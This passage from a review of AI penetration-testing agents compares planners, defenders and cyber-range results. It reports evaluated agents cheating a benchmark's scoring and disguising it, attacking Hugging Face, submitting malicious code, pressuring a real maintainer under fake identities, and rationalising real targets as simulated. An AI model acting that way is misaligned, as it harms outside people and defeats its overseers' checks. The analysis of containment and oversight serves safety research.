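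A mask doesn't show which of the allowed actions is worth taking. The learning-only controller apparently had the same mask and still chose discovery almost every time. CheckMate's planner has the same limitation. On a real network, a mask would also depend on accurate records, as that planner does.

### Stronger and weaker defenders on running machines

StochNASim, CAGE-4 and Cyberwheel only simulate attacks, so no real exploit has to work in them. The studies in CAGE-4 and Cyberwheel also had a defender in every run, so they can't show how much difference the defenders made. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) varied the defender's strength in attacks on two running Windows virtual machines. The attacker, also called ZERO-APT, started with access to one machine and had to complete goals such as stealing passwords or moving to the second machine.

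After each round, a language-model defender read the system logs and reported any attack it found. A language-model judge scored its evidence from 0 to 100. At 75 or above, the round's gains didn't count, and the attacker could not use the detected actions again. The weakest defender had logs full of normal activity and no detection rules. The middle one had clean logs and four rules, and the strongest also had a description of the attacker's methods. All the systems used Claude Opus 4.7. Each percentage comes from 100 runs:

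| Attacker | Weakest defender | Middle defender | Strongest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT, hand-operated | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Every attacker did worse against stronger defenders, and their ranking changed. Aurora, the symbolic planner, outperformed PentestGPT against the weakest defender but did worse than PentestGPT against the others. A test without a capable defender could therefore favour a system that would do worse against one.

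Some of the differences come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They ran Aurora as a fixed script, although the published system can replan a stage when an action fails. Aurora's 0% is therefore stronger evidence against fixed scripts than against symbolic planning. ZERO-APT also received the judge's explanation of each detection, while Claude Code learned only whether the round had succeeded. Real attackers don't get such explanations, so ZERO-APT's lead would probably be smaller in practice.

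ZERO-APT has its own version of a prerequisite mask, in which software checks each of its 775 actions against stated preconditions. It assumes that a precondition holds until the attacker finds otherwise, whereas CheckMate waits until it has recorded the necessary fact. Removing ZERO-APT's action library reduced its success rate from 79% to 48% in a test that assigned one defender strength to each scenario. This removed both the preconditions and the ready-made commands, so the test doesn't show how much the check alone contributed. In one scenario with the weakest defender, the check ruled out a workable route, and ZERO-APT succeeded in 18 of 20 runs while Claude Code succeeded in all 20.

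The defender could only detect attacks and could not disconnect machines or change passwords, as a security team would, so these results cover only part of active defence.

### The 0–55% figure

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) states that defending agents in the group's earlier work reduced attackers' success "by 0–55%". The original source, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues), reports that defenders reduced success *to* 0–55%. Under the original wording, attackers' success against defenders was at most 55%. A reduction by at most 55% would instead leave attackers with almost half of their earlier success even in the defenders' best case.

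The 55% seems to come from one company network on which the attacker captured 11 machines without a defender and 6 with one. But the original range also leaves out some of the study's weaker results. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model:

| Network | Defence | Captured without defence | Captured with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
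| MHBench, 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| MHBench, 6 machines | Agents covering every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | Agents covering every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |
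| Military network | Either model | 16 machines | 0 |

The measured effect of defense ranged from none to complete prevention. Protecting a single machine made little difference because the attacker could use a similar one nearby. On the company network with Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker still gained control of all the user accounts, but took about 12 hours instead of 4. The defender had changed the network's passwords but left default passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new network passwords.

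The complete successes need some qualification too, because on the 30-machine network the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The study counts captured flags and machines, so it doesn't penalise a defence that also locks out legitimate users. In CAGE-4, by contrast, a defender loses points when users' requests fail.

On the military network with no defender, the attacker took about 48 hours over several sessions to capture 16 machines. The attacks against a defender lasted only about 5 and 7 hours, so a fairer baseline is the 3 to 8 machines captured in undefended sessions of 4 to 11 hours. The smaller defending model also contributed little to the defense, because it had set up firewall rules on the wrong machine. Strong passwords and other existing protections stopped the attack.

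The defenders also knew the network's layout, and on the company and military networks they had administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. In addition, the attacker acted conspicuously despite instructions to be discreet, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect intruders.

Balassone and colleagues later ran 20 more defended attacks on the company and military networks, with attackers imitating five known hacking groups. They classified all ten attacks on the company network as compromises and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. They conclude that only the network's layout decided the outcome. This holds for which side won, but the defender's model still affected the damage. On the company network, attackers captured an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when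 alias2-mini did. One of the ten compromises is doubtful because the attacker captured only two firewalls, which doesn't seem to meet the study's definition of a compromise.

Defending agents can also fail because of formatting errors. In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), language models could block network traffic only through reports in a fixed format. The agents contained a simulated attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four of the other five, the software rejected a report because it didn't follow the format.

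Ordinary security settings can substantially reduce attackers' success even without a defending agent. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could keep their access to a system after breaking in. It used 128 tasks, with the system's built-in security controls switched on and off. With three attempts per task, the controls lowered the success rate by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and kept retrying the command with small changes.

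## Goals, task order and scope set by people

Before an exercise starts, people can set the attacker's goal, the order of its tasks, and its scope (the machines, accounts and people the exercise may touch) instead of leaving these decisions to the planner. Each of the three is meant to prevent a different failure.

A precise goal should keep an agent from pursuing the wrong thing or from stopping too early, as Incalmo's planner sometimes did. Giving the agent an order of tasks should prevent planning errors, such as when shell agents pursued many irrelevant tasks on MHBench. A scope protects everyone who hasn't agreed to be attacked. Human testers get their scope from the rules of engagement.

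In the three-machine network described earlier, the goal might be to log in to machine 3. The order might be to take over machine 2, search it and then log in to machine 3. The scope might include only those three machines. An agent can respect any two of these and still violate the third. For example, it could log in to machine 3 in the prescribed order after also trying the password on a supplier's computer.

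### Three ways to divide the planning

In May 2026, Mamun and colleagues published a fairly direct test of how much a human-written task order helps. Their agents attacked an isolated Windows network built to resemble a company's, starting with control of one machine and aiming to read a protected file on another. The first scenario had nine tasks, covering preparation, access, collecting credentials, lateral movement, reading the file and cleaning up. The second had ten tasks of similar types, but the agent had to go through an intermediate machine and gain higher privileges twice.

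The agents worked in three modes:

- **Expert-planned.** A person wrote the list of tasks, fixed their order and time budget, and stated what would count as evidence that each was complete. The agent still had to work out how to carry out each task.
- **Self-planned.** The agent divided the objective into tasks and wrote its own success criteria.
- **Fully autonomous.** The agent received only the objective and whatever it could see from its first machine. It surveyed the network in several rounds and drew a graph of machines, accounts, credentials and possible moves in each round. Software merged the graphs, preferring facts the agent had observed to facts it had inferred.

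Even the fully autonomous agents therefore had more structure than a plain shell agent. Their graph is a kind of attack graph, but a language model wrote the entries, so some could be wrong.

The table gives the number of tasks completed out of the number planned:

| Model | Scenario 1: expert | Scenario 1: self-planned | Scenario 1: autonomous | Scenario 2: expert | Scenario 2: self-planned | Scenario 2: autonomous |
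|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | No result | No result | No result | No result |

With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed the whole first scenario in 17 to 33 minutes. Gemini stalled after three tasks and DeepSeek after one. DeepSeek's scores are poor evidence of its ability because the service hosting the model repeatedly returned errors.

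In the second scenario, no model completed more than six of the expert's ten tasks. The expert had already planned the route, so the missing tasks mostly reflect trouble carrying out the steps. Mamun and colleagues report that expert-planned runs failed when models could not keep a reliable connection on the right machine, could not switch from one account to another, or mistook partial output for success. Among the successful runs, one needed four attempts at a preparation task, and another needed nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens for a single access task.

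Besides the task order, the agent learns from the expert's list that useful credentials exist and at what stage to look for them, which an outside attacker wouldn't know. An agent planning for itself has to discover this, so part of the expert plan's advantage is inside knowledge. The study didn't include a group of agents given the same facts in no particular order, which would have shown how much the order itself helps.

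### Why the percentages mislead

Mamun and colleagues also convert these counts into percentages, but the experiment can't support a comparison between them. In the first scenario, Gemini completed 33% of the expert's tasks, 56% of its own when self-planned and 36% when fully autonomous. The differences more likely arose because Gemini's own tasks were easier, not because the expert's plan hurt its performance.

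In two of the three modes, the agent wrote the task list it was scored on, and these lists varied a lot. In the first scenario, self-planned runs had between 9 and 20 tasks for the same objective. An agent that completed the first two of a route's four difficult steps would score 50% if its list contained only those four steps. It would score 80% if it also listed and completed six easy surveying tasks, even though these brought it no closer to the file.

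Something like this may have happened in the best fully autonomous run. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks (80%) but never reached the file. The four tasks it missed included obtaining administrator credentials and gaining access to the target. It used about 260,000 tokens on one of the credential tasks.

The counts also come from the best run in each configuration. The paper doesn't state how many runs there were, but it mentions runs in both self-directed modes that completed 0 of 20 tasks, so some results left out of the tables were far worse. The unaudited language-model judge adds some further uncertainty to the counts for those two modes.

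A fairer comparison is whether the best run read the protected file. In the first scenario, three of five models read it with the expert's plan, one of five read it when planning for itself, and apparently none of the four fully autonomous agents did. In the second scenario, Mamun and colleagues report no run in any mode that reached the file. I would not put much weight on a difference of two models, but it is consistent with their conclusion that expert plans help.

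The expert's plan had an inconsistent effect on token use and running time. In the first scenario, Sonnet 4.5 used 129,000 tokens and 17 minutes with the plan, compared with 1.25 million tokens and 199 minutes when fully autonomous. In the second scenario, it used more tokens with the plan (515,000) than without it (205,000), in about the same time. A fixed list may keep an agent working on a hard task it would otherwise have abandoned, which helps only if the agent eventually succeeds.

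### A route that wasn't in the plan

In the only self-planned run that reached the file, Opus 4.5 wrote a plan of 20 tasks, the tenth of which was to find an administrator's credentials. Every attempt at that task failed, and the judge marked it as unmet. The agent then gained access another way and read the file. Mamun and colleagues treat this as an atypical success and list it as 100%, although the agent passed 19 of its 20 tasks.

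The fourth task in the expert's plan for the same scenario also requires administrator credentials. An agent that had to finish each task before starting the next would have stopped there with a score of three out of nine, even though the file was within reach. A fixed order could also mislead a defender. If the organisation removed the exposed credentials and repeated the exercise in the same order, the agent would fail at the fourth task and the report would show that the attack no longer worked, even though the other route was still open.

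Another run shows the opposite danger. Sonnet 4.5, also planning for itself, spent 29 minutes searching for credentials and found none. The judge marked the tasks as unmet, but the agent carried on as if it had the access it needed. It tried an older password on a new machine, which failed, and the run ended without reaching the goal. A strict task order would have stopped the agent from moving on without the credentials.

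In both runs, the agent moved on after failing a task, but Opus 4.5 had another way to get what the next step required and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. A good rule would therefore check whether the agent has the facts it needs for the next step rather than whether it completed the previous task. Task orders derived from preconditions work this way, as do the prerequisite masks used with learned controllers. A list written by a person is simpler to produce, but it leaves out any alternative that person didn't think of.

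Fixed lists of actions still make sense for some exercises. If an organisation wants to know whether its monitoring would catch one particular sequence of actions, an agent that uses a different sequence has not carried out the test.

### A task tree built from ATT&CK

People can specify which tasks may follow which and let the model choose among them, which gives it more freedom than a fixed list but less than a free choice. In September 2025, Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues tested this in *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*, using a tree of 30 techniques they selected from ATT&CK. They took the order from an earlier academic framework and from the related techniques mentioned in ATT&CK's entries.

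Each task in the tree has a description, a status, a record of findings and a list of possible next tasks. The system works as follows:

1. The model proposes commands for the current task, and a human tester runs them.
2. The model summarises the output and recommends whether to mark the task as complete. The model or the tester then updates the tree.
3. If the task is complete, the model chooses the next one from the list of permitted successors.
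4. If the model produces five invalid commands, the software marks the task as failed. The model returns to the previous choice and picks something else.

Nakano and colleagues compared this with the original PentestGPT, in which the model writes and maintains the tree itself. They used ten Hack The Box practice machines (four easy, four medium and two hard), which they divided into 103 subtasks. The paper's totals don't match its results for individual machines, so the totals in the table are sums of the individual results. The completion counts differ from the percentages in the paper's abstract by at most one subtask.

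| Model | Subtasks completed: PentestGPT | Subtasks completed: ATT&CK tree | Queries per completed subtask: PentestGPT | Queries per completed subtask: ATT&CK tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14 of 103 | 75 of 103 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 17 of 103 | 76 of 103 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 78 of 103 | 81 of 103 | 17 | 7 |

The ATT&CK tree helped the two weaker models most. Each completed four machines with it and none with PentestGPT. GPT-4 completed five machines with either, and with the tree it completed three more subtasks, all on two medium machines. Its main gain was efficiency, as it needed 530 queries with the tree and 1,334 without it.

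The order of tasks may not have produced these gains. In PentestGPT, the weaker models often rewrote their tree from scratch and lost track of what they had done. Gemini 1.5, for instance, received the results of a scan and then recommended the same scan again. The ATT&CK tree is stored in software, so a model can't erase it by accident. The experiment therefore changed both how the order was set and where the records were kept. Storing the model's own tree in software would separate the two effects, and it might recover a good part of the improvement, given how much a separate memory helped PentestGPT v2.

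A human tester ran every command and could update the status of tasks, which meant judging progress. Nakano and colleagues don't report how often the tester overruled the model.

The task order made no difference to GPT-4 on the two hard machines. With or without the tree, it completed 4 of 8 subtasks on one and 3 of 13 on the other. The smaller models got exactly as far when they used the tree. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. One machine required the model to recognise an obscure vulnerability and the other required advanced features of a testing tool, and a correct list of task types does not provide that knowledge.

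### What the tree rules out

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the agent to 30 techniques makes it less flexible. It can't use any method outside the tree, including a new one. The researchers also left out social engineering, cloud systems, hardware and everything that normally happens after privilege escalation. They expect less restricted agents to do better in the long run, as models become better at planning. But they think the tree will remain useful for helping small models, and for limiting what the attacker does in an audit of one particular threat or in a test where safety is critical.

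The first of these already looks less important. The tree barely helped GPT-4 get further, and in Deng and colleagues' later comparison, plan stores made little difference with GPT-5.2. The tree may still save money, but probably less with better models, because they are less likely to repeat a scan they have just run.

The rule for failed tasks could also rule out a good route. Five invalid commands show that the model can't write the command, but the technique might still work. An agent that is bad at writing commands could therefore spend the rest of the run on worse routes.

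The second use, limiting the attacker, can lead people to confuse task order with scope. A tree of techniques restricts the kinds of action an agent may take, but not the systems it may target. It may include "scan for services", for example, without specifying whose services. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, the tester supplied the target's address and ran each command, so they could have refused any command aimed elsewhere. If software ran the commands, the tree alone wouldn't stop those aimed at other systems.

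Mamun and colleagues similarly describe the expert's plan as a form of governance, and recommend expert oversight partly to control scope. The signs of lost control they report, repeated retries and steps taken without valid credentials, are serious weaknesses in an attack, but they don't show whether an agent would leave other people's systems alone. Tests designed for other purposes produced evidence on that two months later.

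### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did.

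In a benchmark called ExploitGym, each agent had the clear goal of exploiting a program and capturing a flag as proof. The agents were meant to work separately, in isolated environments. But between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the most common reason in the agents' recorded reasoning was to find out how the benchmark's scoring software worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, and others for credentials or shared infrastructure.

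The agent that started the message board had concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. Within hours, agents had found a general way to obtain flags without exploiting anything. They then worried, mistakenly, that the scoring software would fail them if it detected how they had got the flag, and they spent much of their later work making the cheating look legitimate.

This is partly a failure to specify the goal. A flag is supposed to be evidence that the agent exploited the program, but the agents tried to get the flag in other ways. A more exact goal or a better check might have removed the incentive for this form of cheating, but it still wouldn't have specified which systems the agents could use.

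OpenAI and the investigators agreed to restrict the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it doesn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the intrusion went. Most of the activity came from an internal model that Greenblatt calls highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The incident is therefore much better evidence that agents can behave this way than of how often a released model would.

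### The July 2026 incident at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered a separate incident in its own testing on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

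In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full capabilities.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the nine runs influenced others, because one agent left material in public that later agents found and used. The 21% therefore shouldn't be treated as the chance that an independent run would include an unsanctioned action.

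The goal was part of the problem, since AISI concludes that the agents went outside the intended limits to solve the challenge. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within those limits. But agents also went outside them in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

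No one had told the agents to stay off real systems. AISI hadn't specifically ruled out using the open internet in this way or deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. The missing rules don't fully explain the incident, because a human tester asked to break into a practice network wouldn't need to be told to leave strangers alone. A system that does need to be told will cause trouble wherever its instructions are incomplete.

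A stated boundary can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model that believed its instructions would have thought it was attacking simulated systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth at first because it hadn't realised that the transcripts of that incident also involved internet access.

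### Telling the model that the target is real

AISI (2026) reported in October that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. AISI had replayed the situation from the AISI incident in a simulated copy of the original evaluation, where an attack couldn't hurt anyone. The test checked an obvious explanation for the incident, that Mythos 5 had mistaken the people it targeted for part of the simulation. If that were right, telling it otherwise should have stopped the attacks.

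*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the replays, as in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

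Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The replays were simulations, so a model that concluded "none of this is real" was correct, whatever the researchers had told it. One could argue that the attack rate in a replay reveals little about what the model would do to an actual person, but Järviniemi and colleagues reject this as a reason to dismiss the results. The original incident supports them, since Mythos 5 used the same sort of reasoning there and the maintainer was real.

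The replay undermines the idea that an agent will work out its own scope once it knows who would be harmed. It doesn't show that an explicit prohibition would fail. A model might ignore the implications of a fact about the target, such as "this is a real person", and still follow an instruction such as "do not contact anyone outside the test network".

AISI reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but that their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models, so restraint evidently doesn't reliably improve with capability.

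### Why an order of tasks doesn't set a boundary

Order and scope are different kinds of constraint. Suppose an agent takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and $S$ is the set of systems and people it may act on. A required order has the form

$$\text{if } a_i \text{ must precede } a_j, \text{ then } i < j$$

whereas a scope requires

$$\text{target}(a_i) \in S \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first condition doesn't restrict targets, so an agent can meet it while attacking a machine outside $S$. It also allows extra actions between the required ones, so the agent that tries a password on a supplier's computer before logging in to machine 3 has still followed the order.

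An organisation could close the second gap by forbidding every task that isn't on the list, but the result would depend largely on how precisely the list describes each task. Mamun and colleagues' expert plan sets out what the agent should achieve and leaves the means to the agent, which tried up to nine times to complete a single task. On each attempt, the agent could do something the expert didn't foresee. A list that specified every command and target would limit scope quite well, but the agent would then be running a script and would lose the adaptability that made it useful.

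The tests for completing a task don't help much either, because they check for a result, such as a valid password or a copy of the file. An agent that got the password by deceiving an employee of another company would pass unless the test also checked where the password came from.

A fixed order might even make an agent more likely to act outside its permitted scope. If a listed task is impossible and the agent may not skip it, the agent can only give up or find an unintended way to complete it. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and the message board at OpenAI began with an agent that had judged its task unsolvable. Neither incident involved an expert-written sequence of tasks, so the effect of a fixed order remains a guess, but it is a reason to give agents an acceptable way to report failure.

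A fixed library of actions limits what an agent can do somewhat more firmly than a set task order does. For example, none of Incalmo's five tasks involves writing to a stranger. But its planner could aim lateral movement at any machine its software can reach, so the choice of targets needs a separate limit.

AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. It is adding detailed controls on which parts of the internet an evaluation can reach, live monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but without live monitoring AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of identifying it.

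Such controls may make an agent seem less capable than it is, because real attackers can download tools and look things up. AISI had allowed internet access for this reason. Having a person approve every command avoids the problem, and the tester in Nakano and colleagues' study could have done this. But GPT-4 needed 530 queries for ten small practice machines even with the more efficient method, and nobody could have reviewed the work of 1,200 agents command by command.

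## Frontier models on cyber ranges and live networks

A person can write a useful order of tasks only for an attack route that they know or can guess. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a test network for which nobody had planned a route. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. Most comparisons of planners used much weaker models from 2025, so some of their conclusions may no longer hold.

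### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a cyber range (an isolated network built for security exercises) that simulates the internal network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range, with stronger security controls than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

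AISI tested three models, all without human help:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but at the 95% confidence level its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%. The widely quoted time of 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, comes from its fastest run. Its median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

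According to Constantin, the models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. A classical planner can only combine actions that someone has already described, so it could not have used a technique worked out during the attack. A language model could add such actions to the planner's library as it went along, but the model would then be supplying the part that made the attack possible.

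Zero Energy also avoids some weaknesses of older tests. The models solved it the first time AISI used it, with no internet access, so they can't have remembered or looked up a walkthrough. AISI also hadn't created a path to the goal, whereas the builders of MHBench created one for every goal.

The range itself has important limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) summarises from AISI's account. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Although they had no login credentials, they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence about moving through a defended network but weak evidence about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

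Zero Energy has automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. In the ZERO-APT experiments described earlier, every attacker did worse against stronger detection. The 12 out of 12 result may therefore not hold in a monitored network, where defenders would have 15 hours to notice a typical run. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. AISI points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

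AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released versions. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than this range required.

The Astra models still fall short of the maximum score on other tests. The security company Irregular runs a suite called FrontierCyber, which uses real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

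### From two steps to a complete attack

Results on AISI's earlier ranges show how recent this ability is. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of these ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

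More tokens also helped. Progress rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, which means that each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps:

$$\text{steps} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%. If Opus 4.6 had gained the full 59%, its average would have risen from 9.8 to about 15.6 steps, so $b$ would be about 5.8. If the same line continued, reaching an average of 32 steps would take almost 70 billion tokens. A larger budget could improve a model's results considerably, but it was not a practical way to finish the attack.

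The step counts also somewhat overstate the models' progress. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but Folkerts and colleagues estimate that these steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. Later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The estimates of human time are rough, since AISI's later posts give 20 hours for the whole attack.

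No model had finished The Last Ones before Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, according to results that the AI Security Institute published in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and an industrial range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In the study by Folkerts and colleagues, no run had got past the third of seven steps on the industrial range.

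The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the models compared on The Last Ones, which has four subnetworks and about 20 machines. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped, but the contrast suggests that following a chain of planted weaknesses is a different skill from finding a way through a network without planted weaknesses.

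The ranking also depends on which models an attacker can get. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, averaged step 17 of The Last Ones, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a revised estimate of 4.7 months from February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These estimates come from narrow tasks rather than whole networks, so they can't be used to predict when a model will solve a particular range.

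### Agents and professionals on a live network

The Stanford study by Lin, Jones and colleagues, in which Incalmo stalled, used the university's live computer science network instead of a simulation. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports that ten professional penetration testers received student-level credentials and had ten hours to find, exploit and document vulnerabilities. The researchers then ran several existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, on the same network.

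In ARTEMIS, one language model supervises others. When a scan found something interesting, the system started a new sub-agent to investigate it while the rest of the work continued. It ran nearly three sub-agents at a time on average, and sometimes eight. Human testers mostly had to follow one lead at a time.

Lin and colleagues scored findings for technical difficulty and severity. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid, so about two were false. The researchers found that agents generally made more false reports than the professionals, which adds to the cost of using agents because someone has to check each report.

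Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional, but a fair comparison would also include the time people spend checking its reports. Its second place against ten people on one network is also based on a small sample, and the ranking could easily change on a network with different weaknesses.

The existing agents did badly mainly because they stopped early or refused the task, which had little to do with finding the right route. Codex, using GPT-5, stopped after 17 minutes. CyAgent, another general agent, finished in under two hours with either of two models, while ARTEMIS was still submitting vulnerabilities after eight and a half hours. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task immediately. Jones reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused in Claude Code but not in ARTEMIS, so the difference between these systems is partly whether the model agreed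 to do the task.

Jones concludes that common evaluations underestimate what current models can do because they use agents that give up too early. The results support this for the models of 2025. They also show that the scaffold mattered a great deal on a large network. ARTEMIS is a language-model scaffold throughout, so its success is evidence for persistence and parallel work but provides little evidence about whether a symbolic planner would help. Jones, who works for a company that sells AI security testing, also argues that agents can already cause real-world harm. The findings include critical weaknesses, such as default passwords on server-management systems, but the study measured how well agents found vulnerabilities and did not test whether they could carry out a damaging attack from start to finish.

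### Nineteen models on 300 servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, compared 19 models on 300 servers and reported success rates from 10.7% to 69.3%. The top figure is for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 150 of the servers, and it counts a server as captured if the model gained control of a command shell on it in at least one of three attempts. Each attempt ended after a fixed limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

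The success rate for a single attempt is therefore between about 23%, if the model succeeded only once on each server it captured, and 69.3%, if it succeeded three times on each.

The 300 servers also cover only 30 publicly known vulnerabilities, because Luo and colleagues built ten servers around each one. Half of the servers run one secure service alongside the vulnerable one, and the other half run three secure services. A model that can exploit a particular vulnerability will often capture several of the ten servers that have it, so the test is closer to a sample of 30 than of 300.

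The additional secure services reduced the average success rate over all 19 models only slightly, from 38.9% to 36.2%. Luo and colleagues report that success was about 7.3% higher on the simpler servers, which is a relative difference. Three decoys evidently don't make planning much harder, and an attack on one server requires no lateral movement.

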